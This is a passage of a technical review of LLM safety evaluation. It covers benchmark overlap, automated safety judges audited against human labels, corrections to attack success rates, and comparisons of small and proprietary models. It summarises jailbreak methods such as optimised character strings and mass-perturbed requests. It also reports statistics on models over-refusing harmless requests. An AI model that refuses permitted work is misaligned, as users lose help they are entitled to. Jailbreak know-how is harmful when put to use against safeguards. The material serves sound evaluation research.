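A repeatable score can also mislead if the model trained on requests much like those in the test. This can happen with WildJailbreak because it was built as training data and other researchers also use it for testing. A few language models wrote its disguised requests using the same set of tricks, so a model trained on some of them and tested on the rest is tested on new requests in a familiar style.

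The dataset partly addresses this by including harmless requests disguised with the same tricks as the harmful ones. A student that had only learned to refuse anything in that style would refuse these too, so testing on both kinds, as Wang and colleagues did with SGASA, can detect this shortcut. Measuring how the student handles tricks missing from the dataset requires a test from another source.

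A separate test is hard to find because benchmarks draw on one another. About 10% of StrongREJECT's questions come from AdvBench and another 10% from DAN, the collection of online jailbreaks used to test EASE. HarmBench's plain requests are partly modelled on AdvBench, and SALAD-Bench includes AdvBench and seven other sets. A model trained on AdvBench has therefore seen part of several later tests. PolicyAlign's average ASR covers both StrongREJECT and AdvBench, so it may count some requests twice.

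Splitting a dataset at random does little to separate training from test data if many of its requests mean the same thing. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, so a random split will almost certainly leave some in both parts. HarmBench sets aside 100 tasks for development and 410 for testing, and it forbids developers to tune a model on the test tasks or on any others with the same meaning. This rule is difficult to follow with data generated under guidelines, because a model that writes thousands of requests about weapons or fraud will probably produce some that match the test tasks. Developers can search their training data for requests with the same meaning as test tasks, as the STAR-1 team did, and report how many they removed.

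### Why a safety score needs an over-refusal score beside it

In the earlier example, a model C that refuses every request would score 1.00 under all four treatments. Its adjusted score would also be 1.00, the same as that of a model that refuses only what it should. Zeng and colleagues accept that refusing everything in AIR-Bench may not be ideal, since some categories, such as medical or legal advice, call for different behaviour depending on the place and use.

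XSTest easily detects the fault in model C, but an average over the test's 250 safe questions can hide a narrower fault. GPT-4 refused only 6.4% of them outright, but it refused 52% of those about private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Researchers can report results for each type of question separately, but each type has only 25 questions, so one answer changes its result by four percentage points.

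The harmless requests used to test for over-refusal should also resemble the harmful ones in the safety test. XSTest's questions are single plain sentences, so its score may not change if training has taught a model to refuse every long role-play. That model's attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreaks will fall, but it will also refuse a novelist's harmless request to draft dialogue as a role-play. WildJailbreak's harmless disguised requests can detect this problem. Neither set measures the quality of the answers. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, so a damaged model can pass it with wrong or irrelevant replies, and a test of ordinary ability has to catch those.

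## Audits of automated judges against human labels

Nearly every attack success rate (ASR) reported so far is calculated from a judge's verdicts. Even a well-designed benchmark gives a wrong rate if the judge makes mistakes, and the size of the error can only be measured by checking the verdicts against human labels. Mistakes distort a comparison most when the judge makes them more often on one model than on the other, for example because a small model's writing is harder to classify.

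### How judges are built and normally validated

The two main ways to build a judge are to prompt a general model, such as GPT-4o, with the answer and a definition of harm, or to fine-tune a model on labelled answers only to judge. Llama Guard and HarmBench's own classifier, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, are fine-tuned judges. Some judges return a label. Others return a score, and researchers choose the threshold above which an answer counts as harmful.

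Small choices in a judge's prompt can determine its verdict. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o three worked examples and asked whether each answer was safe and, if so, how informative it was on a scale from 1 to 10. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) limited its judges to one-word verdicts. For several test sets, the judges saw the answer without the request and chose between "refusal" and "accept". For HarmBench, the prompt told them to count any answer that did not clearly refuse as a successful attack. One model with 27 billion parameters replied to a harmful request with a long string of punctuation marks, and most of the judges, following this instruction, labelled the reply a success.

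To validate a judge, developers run it on a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled and report how often it agrees with them. Simple agreement flatters a judge when most answers are harmless, so many developers also report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Strong general models usually reach a much higher kappa. Hashemzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work that found a kappa of about 0.80, roughly the level at which people agree with one another.

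Two other measures separate missed harm from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Either can change when researchers move a judge from its validation set to a new experiment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) gives three reasons: jailbreaks can distort the wording of answers, each model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

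### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Schwinn and colleagues measured the effect by attacking four open models with 100 of HarmBench's requests. Two of the models were small (Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion), and the other two had 27 and 32 billion. The five attacks were repeating the plain request, using strings of characters found by optimisation, running the same search guided by a judge, sending thousands of randomly altered copies of the request, and having a second model rewrite it. People then rated 6,642 answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers to rate the rest. They checked 90 of the outside ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

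The main test used 2,746 answers, sampled so that harmful and harmless ones were equally common for every pairing of model and attack. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time. Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and two other judges averaged 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama's answers to plain requests, compared with 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the score threshold for labeling an answer harmful would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless answer from Llama, the judge JailJudge scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones.

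The main limit of this audit is that people rated only answers that another judge, a fine-tuned model from the StrongREJECT team, had already flagged as harmful. Nobody read the answers it had passed, so the audit cannot show how much harm judges miss. The sample is also harder than usual, because it leaves out plain refusals and every harmless answer in it is one that the first judge wrongly flagged. For example, a judge that is right on 99% of 900 plain refusals and 55% of 100 flagged answers has an overall accuracy of 94.6%, so the same judge can do very well in validation and still be near chance on flagged answers. However, the flagged answers are the ones that an ASR counts as successful attacks. It is unclear how often the flagging judge was right, because the paper's counts of harmful and harmless answers do not match the percentages beside them.

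Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The raters counted attempts to help as harmful even if they would fail in practice, and also counted partial help with many caveats. A judge with a narrower definition would label some of these responses harmless. Definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the HarmBench classifier also counts failed attempts and did no better. None of the four judges was a current general model such as Claude or GPT, which might have done better.

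False alarms matter more when an attacker can try many times. If a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ harmless answers is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With $f$ at 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless answers is 64%, and standard tests count a request as broken as soon as the judge flags one answer. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the attack that used up to 10,000 altered copies of each request had the highest ASR before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before treating the model as broken. A test with one answer to each fixed request avoids this particular problem.

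### Whether judges follow a changed guideline

When a guideline defines what is safe, the judge has to apply that definition rather than the idea of safety it learned in training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, including three specialised safety models, do this. They started with a definition close to those of the large developers, then changed it. One new version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted even neutral information on a sensitive topic as unsafe, so asking where to find resources on self-harm would be a violation.

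On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Removing the definition changed accuracy by no more than about two points, so the judges had evidently done well with the original definition because it matched their training.

The same judges could follow instructions when safety was not involved. Most of them labelled every item correctly when told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which mislabelled at least 15% of items that were dangerous in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. Alloula and colleagues also repeated the tests of the two changed definitions with the labels "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", and more than twice as many verdicts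 changed. The judges could therefore apply the definitions, but they reverted to what they had learned when the label was "unsafe".

Most of these tests judged requests, although the results were similar on 1,000 answers to requests from SORRY-Bench. The changed definitions also contradict ordinary safety training more sharply than most developers' guidelines do. A judge that ignores a guideline's text will do little harm where the guideline forbids what every other guideline forbids, but it will misjudge answers where the guideline differs from the others. For example, the tracking rule permits explaining how to find a hidden tracker, and a judge that treats all advice about trackers as unsafe would mark a model down for obeying the rule. Judges probably make fewer of these errors on rules about tone or formatting, like many of SpecAlign's, because safety training doesn't teach them anything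 that conflicts with those rules.

A developer can check for this by running the judge on the same answers with the guideline, without it, and with one clause reversed. If the verdicts barely change, the judge is not applying the guideline. A good score on a standard benchmark can't replace this check, since Alloula and colleagues found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new definition.

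### Apologies and disagreements

The wording of an answer can influence a judge as much as its content. Schwinn and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Safety training often teaches a small model to begin with an apology, so a judge may pass an answer that apologises and then complies. The same error can affect comparisons of one model before and after training, because training changes the model's style as well as its behaviour. Han and Takahashi list mismatches in both directions, including answers that open with a refusal but are labelled as successful attacks, and answers that open with headings for methods of attack but are labelled as refusals.

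Their study also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of judge. They tested a patch that strengthens refusal by adding a fixed change to a model's weights, without further training. Three judges labelled the same answers from models with and without the patch. The table shows the change in safety score in percentage points, averaged over several public fine-tuned versions of each model. Positive numbers mean the patched models were judged safer.

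| Patched model | Qwen3.5-27B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Gemma-3-4B as judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 | +5.6 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, using only the Llama judge would give a slight improvement, while using only the Gemma judge would give a severe decline. The majority vote is not fully comparable with the single judges in this row, because the single-judge figures leave out one of the four fine-tuned versions. For Llama-3.2-1B, they leave out two of eight. The row for Llama-3.1-8B is complete, but the sign of the change still depends on the judge. The rule for combining votes also matters. If one vote for refusal had been enough to count an answer as safe, the gain on Qwen3-1.7B would have been 23.4 points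 instead of 3.5.

These three judges disagreed unusually often. They were unanimous on 22.4% of 275,966 answers, but with two possible labels, three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. The Qwen and Gemma judges agreed on only 36.2%, while two coin flips would match 50% of the time. Rates this low suggest that one of the judges was faulty or that the software misread its output, not merely that the answers were hard to classify. Han and Takahashi collected no human labels, so nobody knows which judge was most accurate.

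Voting helps only if judges make different mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged an answer, the fourth could be right as rarely as 17% of the time.

### When a second judge confirms the result

Other evidence is more favourable to judges. Hashemzadeh and colleagues wanted models to give safe, informative answers instead of blanket refusals. They trained a small add-on module on harmful answers for each kind of harm, then used 800 safe answers from GPT-4 to train a router that combines the modules. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged them again with the same instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge called safe.

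| Judge | Mistral-7B, before → after | Qwen2.5-3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.4% → 90.8% | 11.6% → 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.4% → 95.3% | 21.0% → 67.2% |

With Claude as judge, the gain shrinks from 73 to 59 points for the Mistral model and from 51 to 46 for the Qwen model. The size of the improvement depends on the judge, but both models clearly improve. On a separate sample of 500 answers, GPT-4o's safety labels agreed with Claude's 92% of the time and with Llama Guard 3's 84% of the time.

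Three of the researchers also read 152 answers, half of which GPT-4o had labeled safe and half unsafe. On average they overturned nine of the 76 "unsafe" labels and one or two of the 76 "safe" ones, so GPT-4o was somewhat too strict. One rater overturned five of the "unsafe" labels and another overturned fifteen. The raters were also judging the output of their own method. Unlike the larger audit, this one included answers that GPT-4o had labeled safe, and the raters found little harm in them.

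The two sets of findings are compatible. Hashemzadeh and colleagues used stronger judges on mostly undisguised requests and measured a very large effect, while Schwinn and colleagues examined older judges on answers selected because they had been flagged. A gain of 50 points can remain clear despite judge errors that would hide a gain of one point. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) reduced the average ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.42% after supervised fine-tuning to 1.00% with ordinary DPO and 0.81% with their own variant. The 0.19-point difference between the two DPO methods is far smaller than the disagreements between judges described here.

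### Correcting a harmful rate for the judge's errors

With enough human labels, researchers can estimate the true rate of harmful answers from the observed one. Let $\pi$ be the true rate, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the harmful answers and a share $1-Sp$ of the harmless ones, so the observed rate is

$$r=\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

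$$\pi=\frac{r+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Suppose that a small model scores 12% and a proprietary model 10%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.92 for the small model and 0.98 for the proprietary one, perhaps because the small model's harmless answers are often confused. The corrected rates are

$$\frac{0.12+0.92-1}{0.85+0.92-1}=\frac{0.04}{0.77}\approx 5.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.10+0.98-1}{0.85+0.98-1}=\frac{0.08}{0.83}\approx 9.6\%$$

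The small model now looks safer. Counting 1,000 answers from each model shows where the reversal comes from.

| | Small model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 52 | 96 |
| Harmful and flagged | 44 | 82 |
| Harmless but flagged | 76 | 18 |
| All flagged answers | 120 | 100 |

If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the order could not reverse. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

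$$r_1-r_2=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(Se+Sp-1)$$

so equal errors shrink the gap but keep its direction, provided that the judge is better than chance. The same holds for one model before and after training. Judges with known faults can therefore still rank models correctly, as long as the faults affect every model alike.

The correction also becomes less reliable as $Se+Sp-1$ approaches zero. On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 55% makes this factor 0.10, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten. At 50% accuracy, the factor is zero and the correction is undefined, since the judge's verdicts then contain no information about harm.

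Errors in the estimates used to compute the corrected rate carry over into it. If people label 200 harmless answers from the small model and the judge passes 92% of them, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 0.88 to 0.96. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 9.6%, which is barely enough to establish the reversal even if all the other numbers are exact. With 1,000 labelled answers, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 7.2%. Specificity measured on another model is not a substitute, because the judge's specificity differs between models.

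Schwinn and colleagues used a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In the example, precision is 37% for the small model and 82% for the proprietary one, giving rates of 4.4% and 8.2%. Both rates are too low, because this method removes false alarms without adding the harm the judge missed. To estimate missed harm, people have to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed. If they find no harmful answers in a sample of 300, the true share could still be as high as about 1%.

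Missed harm matters most for models that look very safe, as many students do after training. If a judge flags 2% of a student's answers, false alarms can account for at most those 2%, but the harmful answers it missed could make up any share of the other 98%. With no false alarms, the true rate of harmful answers would be 2.4% if the judge catches 85% of them and 6% if it catches a third.

### One model family in several roles

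Sensitivity can fall that far if the judge that scores a student also helped to train it, as Llama Guard did in EASE and Qwen3Guard in ASCL. Suppose an untrained model gives 400 harmful answers to 1,000 requests. The judge flags 360 of them but misses 40 that give a stern warning before the harmful advice, so the measured ASR is 36%. The developer uses the same judge to filter the training data, which removes the obvious harm but leaves the disguised harm in. After training, the student gives 20 obviously harmful answers and still gives the 40 disguised ones. The measured ASR is now 2%, while the true rate is 6%, and the same judge's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 33%.

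Preference training can build a judge's errors into the student even more directly. Hu and colleagues have the student write several answers to each request, each with reasoning and a final reply. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the reply and the whole answer. Two answers become a preference pair if their overall scores are far enough apart, and DPO weights each part by how much the two answers' scores for it differ. If the reasoning scores differ by one point and the reply scores by four, the reply gets 80% of the weight. If an apology lowered the judge's harmfulness scores, it would therefore affect both which answer the student learns to prefer and which part counts most. The student would learn to apologise, and the same judge would then score it as safer.

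The model that judges the results can also be related to the model that wrote the training answers. In Hashemzadeh and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 wrote the safe answers and GPT-4o was the main judge, which might favour text in its predecessor's style. Claude's scores provide a partial check for this bias. On the main test set, Claude rated the trained Mistral model slightly higher than GPT-4o did, and it showed a smaller gain from training only because it was more lenient towards the untrained model. This pattern doesn't suggest favouritism by GPT-4o. On four outside benchmarks, however, Claude rated the trained model 2 to 8 points lower than GPT-4o did. The paper gives no Claude scores for the untrained model on those benchmarks, so the difference could reflect either favouritism by GPT-4o or stricter scoring by Claude.

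Using judges from different model families for filtering and testing, as STAR-1 does with GPT-4o and Llama Guard, reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the judges can still make the same mistakes. Human raters provide a more independent check on the trained student's answers if they do not know which model wrote each answer and also read some that the judge passed. In the example of the disguised warnings, about 4% of the passed answers are harmful, so a random sample of 300 passed answers would contain about 12 harmful ones.

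## Comparisons with proprietary models and when they are valid

A developer who has trained a small model under a guideline may want to claim that it is now as safe as a leading proprietary model. Most of the experiments so far compared versions of one small model, so a faulty benchmark or judge often affected both versions similarly. A small model and a proprietary one differ in size, age, training and surrounding software, so the same fault can distort their scores by very different amounts.

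### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe only the patients in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new treatment is better assumes that the figures are good estimates for future patients and that three-year survival is the right measure, although side effects and cost may matter too. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be worthless, no matter how many patients took part.

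An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given a range of requests, a definition of harm and limits on what the attacker can do. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the two probabilities be worth comparing, unlike two-year and three-year survival rates. Measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its own probability accurately. A clinical trial that recorded some deaths as survivals would fail this second condition.

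Attack success rates (ASRs) often can't be meaningfully compared when the number of attempts differs. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. Their attack sampled 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival sampled only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed.

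Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge flagged at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% with one attempt each. A developer who tests a small model once per request and compares the result with a proprietary model's ASR from a paper that allowed 50 attempts would greatly overstate how safe the small model is by comparison.

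Measurement validity can fail because of the requests used. Chu and colleagues' supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of Chu and colleagues' ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Any comparison that applies a developer's own guideline to a proprietary model can have the same problem, because the model's provider may deliberately allow answers that the guideline forbids.

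Changing the judge can reverse which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) in which, with a rule-based judge, one jailbreak had an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Such errors can occur even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. In another of their examples, two systems both give harmful answers half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. But the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

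### How open and proprietary models compare in surveys

The largest survey here, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), tested 72 models as controllers of a hospital robot. Each model was given a description of a simulated patient room and 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and could refuse or reply with commands for the robot. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones.

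Size and release date explain part of this gap. Among the open models, larger and newer ones were safer. In a regression on both factors, an increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower, and a release date one standard deviation later was associated with a rate 13 points lower. After accounting for size and date, the regression found almost no difference between open model families, though it covered only four.

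Newer proprietary models were also safer, but proprietary models still tended to have lower violation rates than open models of the same age, so age cannot explain the whole gap. Size might explain much of the rest, but Nakao and Takemoto could not check because providers do not publish it. The mix of models also affects the medians. Fourteen of the open models were medical versions of general models, and half of these versions had higher violation rates than the models they were based on. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, so a developer could easily beat a proprietary model by choosing a weak one for the comparison.

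Within the Claude and Gemini families, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions, so a lower violation rate did not always mean better judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. A small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, refused the most, at 57%.

A short safety reminder in the prompt lowered the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one medical model with 4 billion parameters refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

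The survey relied on a single judge, and GPT models both wrote the instructions and judged the answers, which could favour the GPT models tested. That alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, particularly as the Claude and Gemini models had lower average rates than the GPT models. The survey did not include jailbreaks, so the proprietary models' advantage might be smaller or larger under attack.

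*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found no such clear division. It tested 12 models as agents carrying out office tasks with simulated tools in 1,072 scenarios. In one, a summary says a building has passed every inspection, but the records show a fire inspection is still pending. Over several messages, a simulated user presses the agent to approve the building anyway. Four judges from three developers decided whether the agent had behaved unsafely in each scenario, and most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of cases.

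The open-weight GLM-5.1 was safer than several proprietary models. Only the two Claude models were safer, behaving unsafely in fewer than 10% of cases. The least safe model, Llama 3.3 70B, was also open and behaved unsafely in over 80% of cases, but the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash and Doubao-Seed-1.6 both exceeded 70%.

The two surveys are consistent if publishing a model's weights matters less than its size, how recent it is and how its developer trained it. Nakao and Takemoto tested many small and older open models, while the open models Jia and colleagues tested all had far more than 20 billion parameters. GLM-5.1's results are therefore not evidence that a small model can match a proprietary one. Neither survey was designed to test small models trained on guideline-conditioned data, so the 49-point gap does not show how much such training could improve them.

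### Small and large versions of proprietary models

Proprietary families also contain cheaper, smaller models. In *SAGE*, which is unrelated to the previous study despite its name, Eslamimehr (2026) sent the same 84 requests to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The harmful compliance score runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific, usable and convincing harmful answer. The other columns show how useful the model is on harmless requests and how well it points the user to a safe alternative when it refuses a harmful one.

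| Model | Harmful compliance | Usefulness | Safe alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.012 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.024 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.021 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

GPT-5 mini and nano hardly differed from GPT-5 in harmful compliance, but they were less useful and suggested fewer safe alternatives. Attack success rate (ASR) would not show this difference, but scoring responses against a guideline that contains the tracking rule would, because that rule requires the model to suggest an open alternative. Smaller models did not always do worse. Haiku, the cheaper of the two Claude models in the table, scored about as well as Sonnet.

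The evidence is limited because only 449 of 1,588 attempts to judge an answer succeeded. In some categories of harm, many pairs of models had only one shared answer to compare. GPT-5 scored higher overall than mini and nano, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the overall score combines safety with usefulness, so it does not show that the smaller versions were more dangerous. The test also included few disguised requests and no long conversations, where the models might have differed more.

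### Labrador and the claim to surpass GPT-4

Claims that a small model matches a proprietary one go back several years. In *Ensuring Safe and High-Quality Outputs*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Labrador, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo first wrote guidelines for about 153,000 requests, and removing near-duplicates left a library of 33,000 guidelines. A retrieval model then found suitable guidelines for each of about 28,000 training instructions, and a language model answered each instruction with those guidelines in its context. Labrador's training data contained the instructions and answers but not the guidelines.

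Luo and colleagues write in their abstract that Labrador "surpasses GPT-4 in alignment capabilities". In the main text, they support this with one comparison, on 939 requests that a responsible model should not answer. A classifier rated 98.1% of Labrador's answers harmless, compared with 97.6% of GPT-4's, a difference of about five answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored higher than both, at 98.5%. On the other two benchmarks, they compare Labrador in the main text only with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, an open model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

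The same experiment also tested GPT-4 with the retrieved guidelines in its context, and it scored 99.7%, higher than Labrador. This comparison is fairer because Labrador was trained on answers written under guidelines, so the two models had comparable information. The test contained no harmless requests, so it could not measure over-refusal.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) had already warned that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers pick up its confident style more readily than its knowledge, and that human raters can mistake that style for knowledge. The warning also applies to safety evaluations whenever a judge rewards a polite refusal or a familiar tone. Labrador is now useful mainly as an early example of a claim that went well beyond what was tested.

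### Qwen3-4B and the nonsense questions

A more recent claim comes from Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers. In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) adapted and shortened Anthropic's constitution for Claude and used it to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The training requests came from BeaverTails and concerned violence, incitement, aiding crime and violations of privacy. The most successful version used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher was a frozen copy of the same model and only the teacher had the constitution in its context.

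The test, BullshitBench, was on a different subject. It contains 100 questions that make no sense, and a model should point this out rather than try to answer. One question is how to reorganise code review once programmers accept every suggestion from an AI tool unchanged, given that they now accept 64% and the figure is rising by 8 percentage points a quarter. Kirkby and O'Neill used 50 of the questions and had three judges score each answer. They report that the trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro and approached GPT-5.4.

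They also tried an off-policy variant, in which the student trained on answers the teacher wrote. The teacher, constitution and training objective were the same, but the student did no better on the nonsense questions than the original model. Reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring answers against the constitution, didn't help either, nor did SFT on revised answers. This agrees with other evidence that correcting a student's own text can work better than giving it finished answers. But the post does not describe repeated training runs, and a different random seed might change the ranking.

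Kirkby and O'Neill rewrote the other 50 questions so that they made sense, to check that the trained models were not rejecting everything. The question about code review, for example, would become one about when the acceptance rate is likely to level off. None of the trained models wrongly refused these questions, and all but one of the methods left the answers about equally helpful. This is good evidence against blanket refusal on ordinary topics. But none of the rewritten questions concerned safety, so the test could not detect whether the student had begun to refuse harmless questions about knives or medicines.

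The post also reports no test on harmful requests, although the student trained on them. A model can recognise a false premise about software and still explain where to hide a tracker in a car. The result suggests that a constitution can influence behaviour outside the training topics, but it does not show how safe Qwen3-4B is compared with Gemini 3 Pro. Kirkby and O'Neill do not claim that the student has fully learned constitutional alignment.

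### What 50 questions can show

Even as a test of spotting nonsense, 50 questions leave a wide margin of error. If a model rejects a share $p$ of $n$ questions, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $n=50$, this is 0.139, or about 14 percentage points either way. A model that scored 50% could have a true rate from 36% to 64% on questions of this kind.

The margin for the difference between two models is wider still, at nearly 20 points if their errors are independent. It shrinks when both models answer the same questions, because some questions are hard for both. If they give different results on only 10 of the 50 questions, with each model doing better on five, the margin is about 12 points. So two models could appear level even if one were really 10 points better.

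Adding questions shrinks the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many. With Labrador's 939 requests, the margin on its difference from GPT-4 is about 1.3 points, still more than twice the 0.5-point lead. These calculations treat the questions as a random sample of the requests that matter. If a benchmark leaves out a kind of request, adding more of the same questions will not show how the model handles it.

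A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two models are equally safe, because a small enough test will give that result for almost any pair. To show that a small model is as safe as a proprietary one, a developer has to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

### AlquistCoder: a narrow task and a filtered system

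A small model has a better chance of matching a larger one on a single, well-defined task. *AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes a Python assistant they built for an Amazon security competition from a supplied model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 500,000 synthetic and 200,000 public examples, then applied DPO. Their "constitutions" are mostly lists of topics, algorithms and known security flaws that keep the synthetic data varied, so they differ from the guidelines in most of the work described here.

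The finished system also has two small filters. One classifies each request as harmless, sensitive or malicious, and the other checks the generated code for vulnerabilities. The table shows results on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The first two columns give the share of code in which the benchmark's tool found no vulnerability, and the last column gives refusals of legitimate computer security requests.

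| System | Code from instructions | Code completion | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlquistCoder with filters | 94.0% | 89.5% | 12.0% |
| AlquistCoder without filters | 92.6% | 89.2% | 3.9% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 67.2% | 70.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4 | 62.7% | 49.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 0.3% |

A lead of about 30 points over GPT-4 is far too large to be sampling error, and it hardly depends on the filters. Training a small model for one task can make it better than a general model at that task. But GPT-4 also did worse than GPT-3.5 at completing code, so a high score here is weak evidence of a model's overall strength. Kobza and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from a public leaderboard, and GPT-4 was already an old model by then. Newer proprietary models might do much better, especially if instructed to avoid the same security flaws.

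The filters mainly increased refusals, from 3.9% to 12.0%. The request filter blocked 95% of malicious requests from the team's own automated attacker but only 14.5% of those from rival teams in the competition. Many of the rival teams' requests had a safe answer, so blocking all of them would have been wrong.

### Bare weights against a filtered service

A proprietary model's provider may also run filters around it, and an outside researcher usually can't switch them off. Testing the provider's service against a small model without filters therefore compares a whole system with one component. Kobza and colleagues do the reverse in another comparison, testing AlquistCoder with its filters against Llama 3.1-8B without any.

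Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests. Its filter blocks 20, and the model gives harmful answers to eight of the other 80, so the service's rate of harmful answers is 8%. If a researcher discards the blocked requests as errors, the rate becomes 10%. Without the filter, the model's rate could be as high as 28%, if it would have given harmful answers to all 20 blocked requests. A small model with an ASR of 12% would be less safe than the service but possibly much safer than the model inside it.

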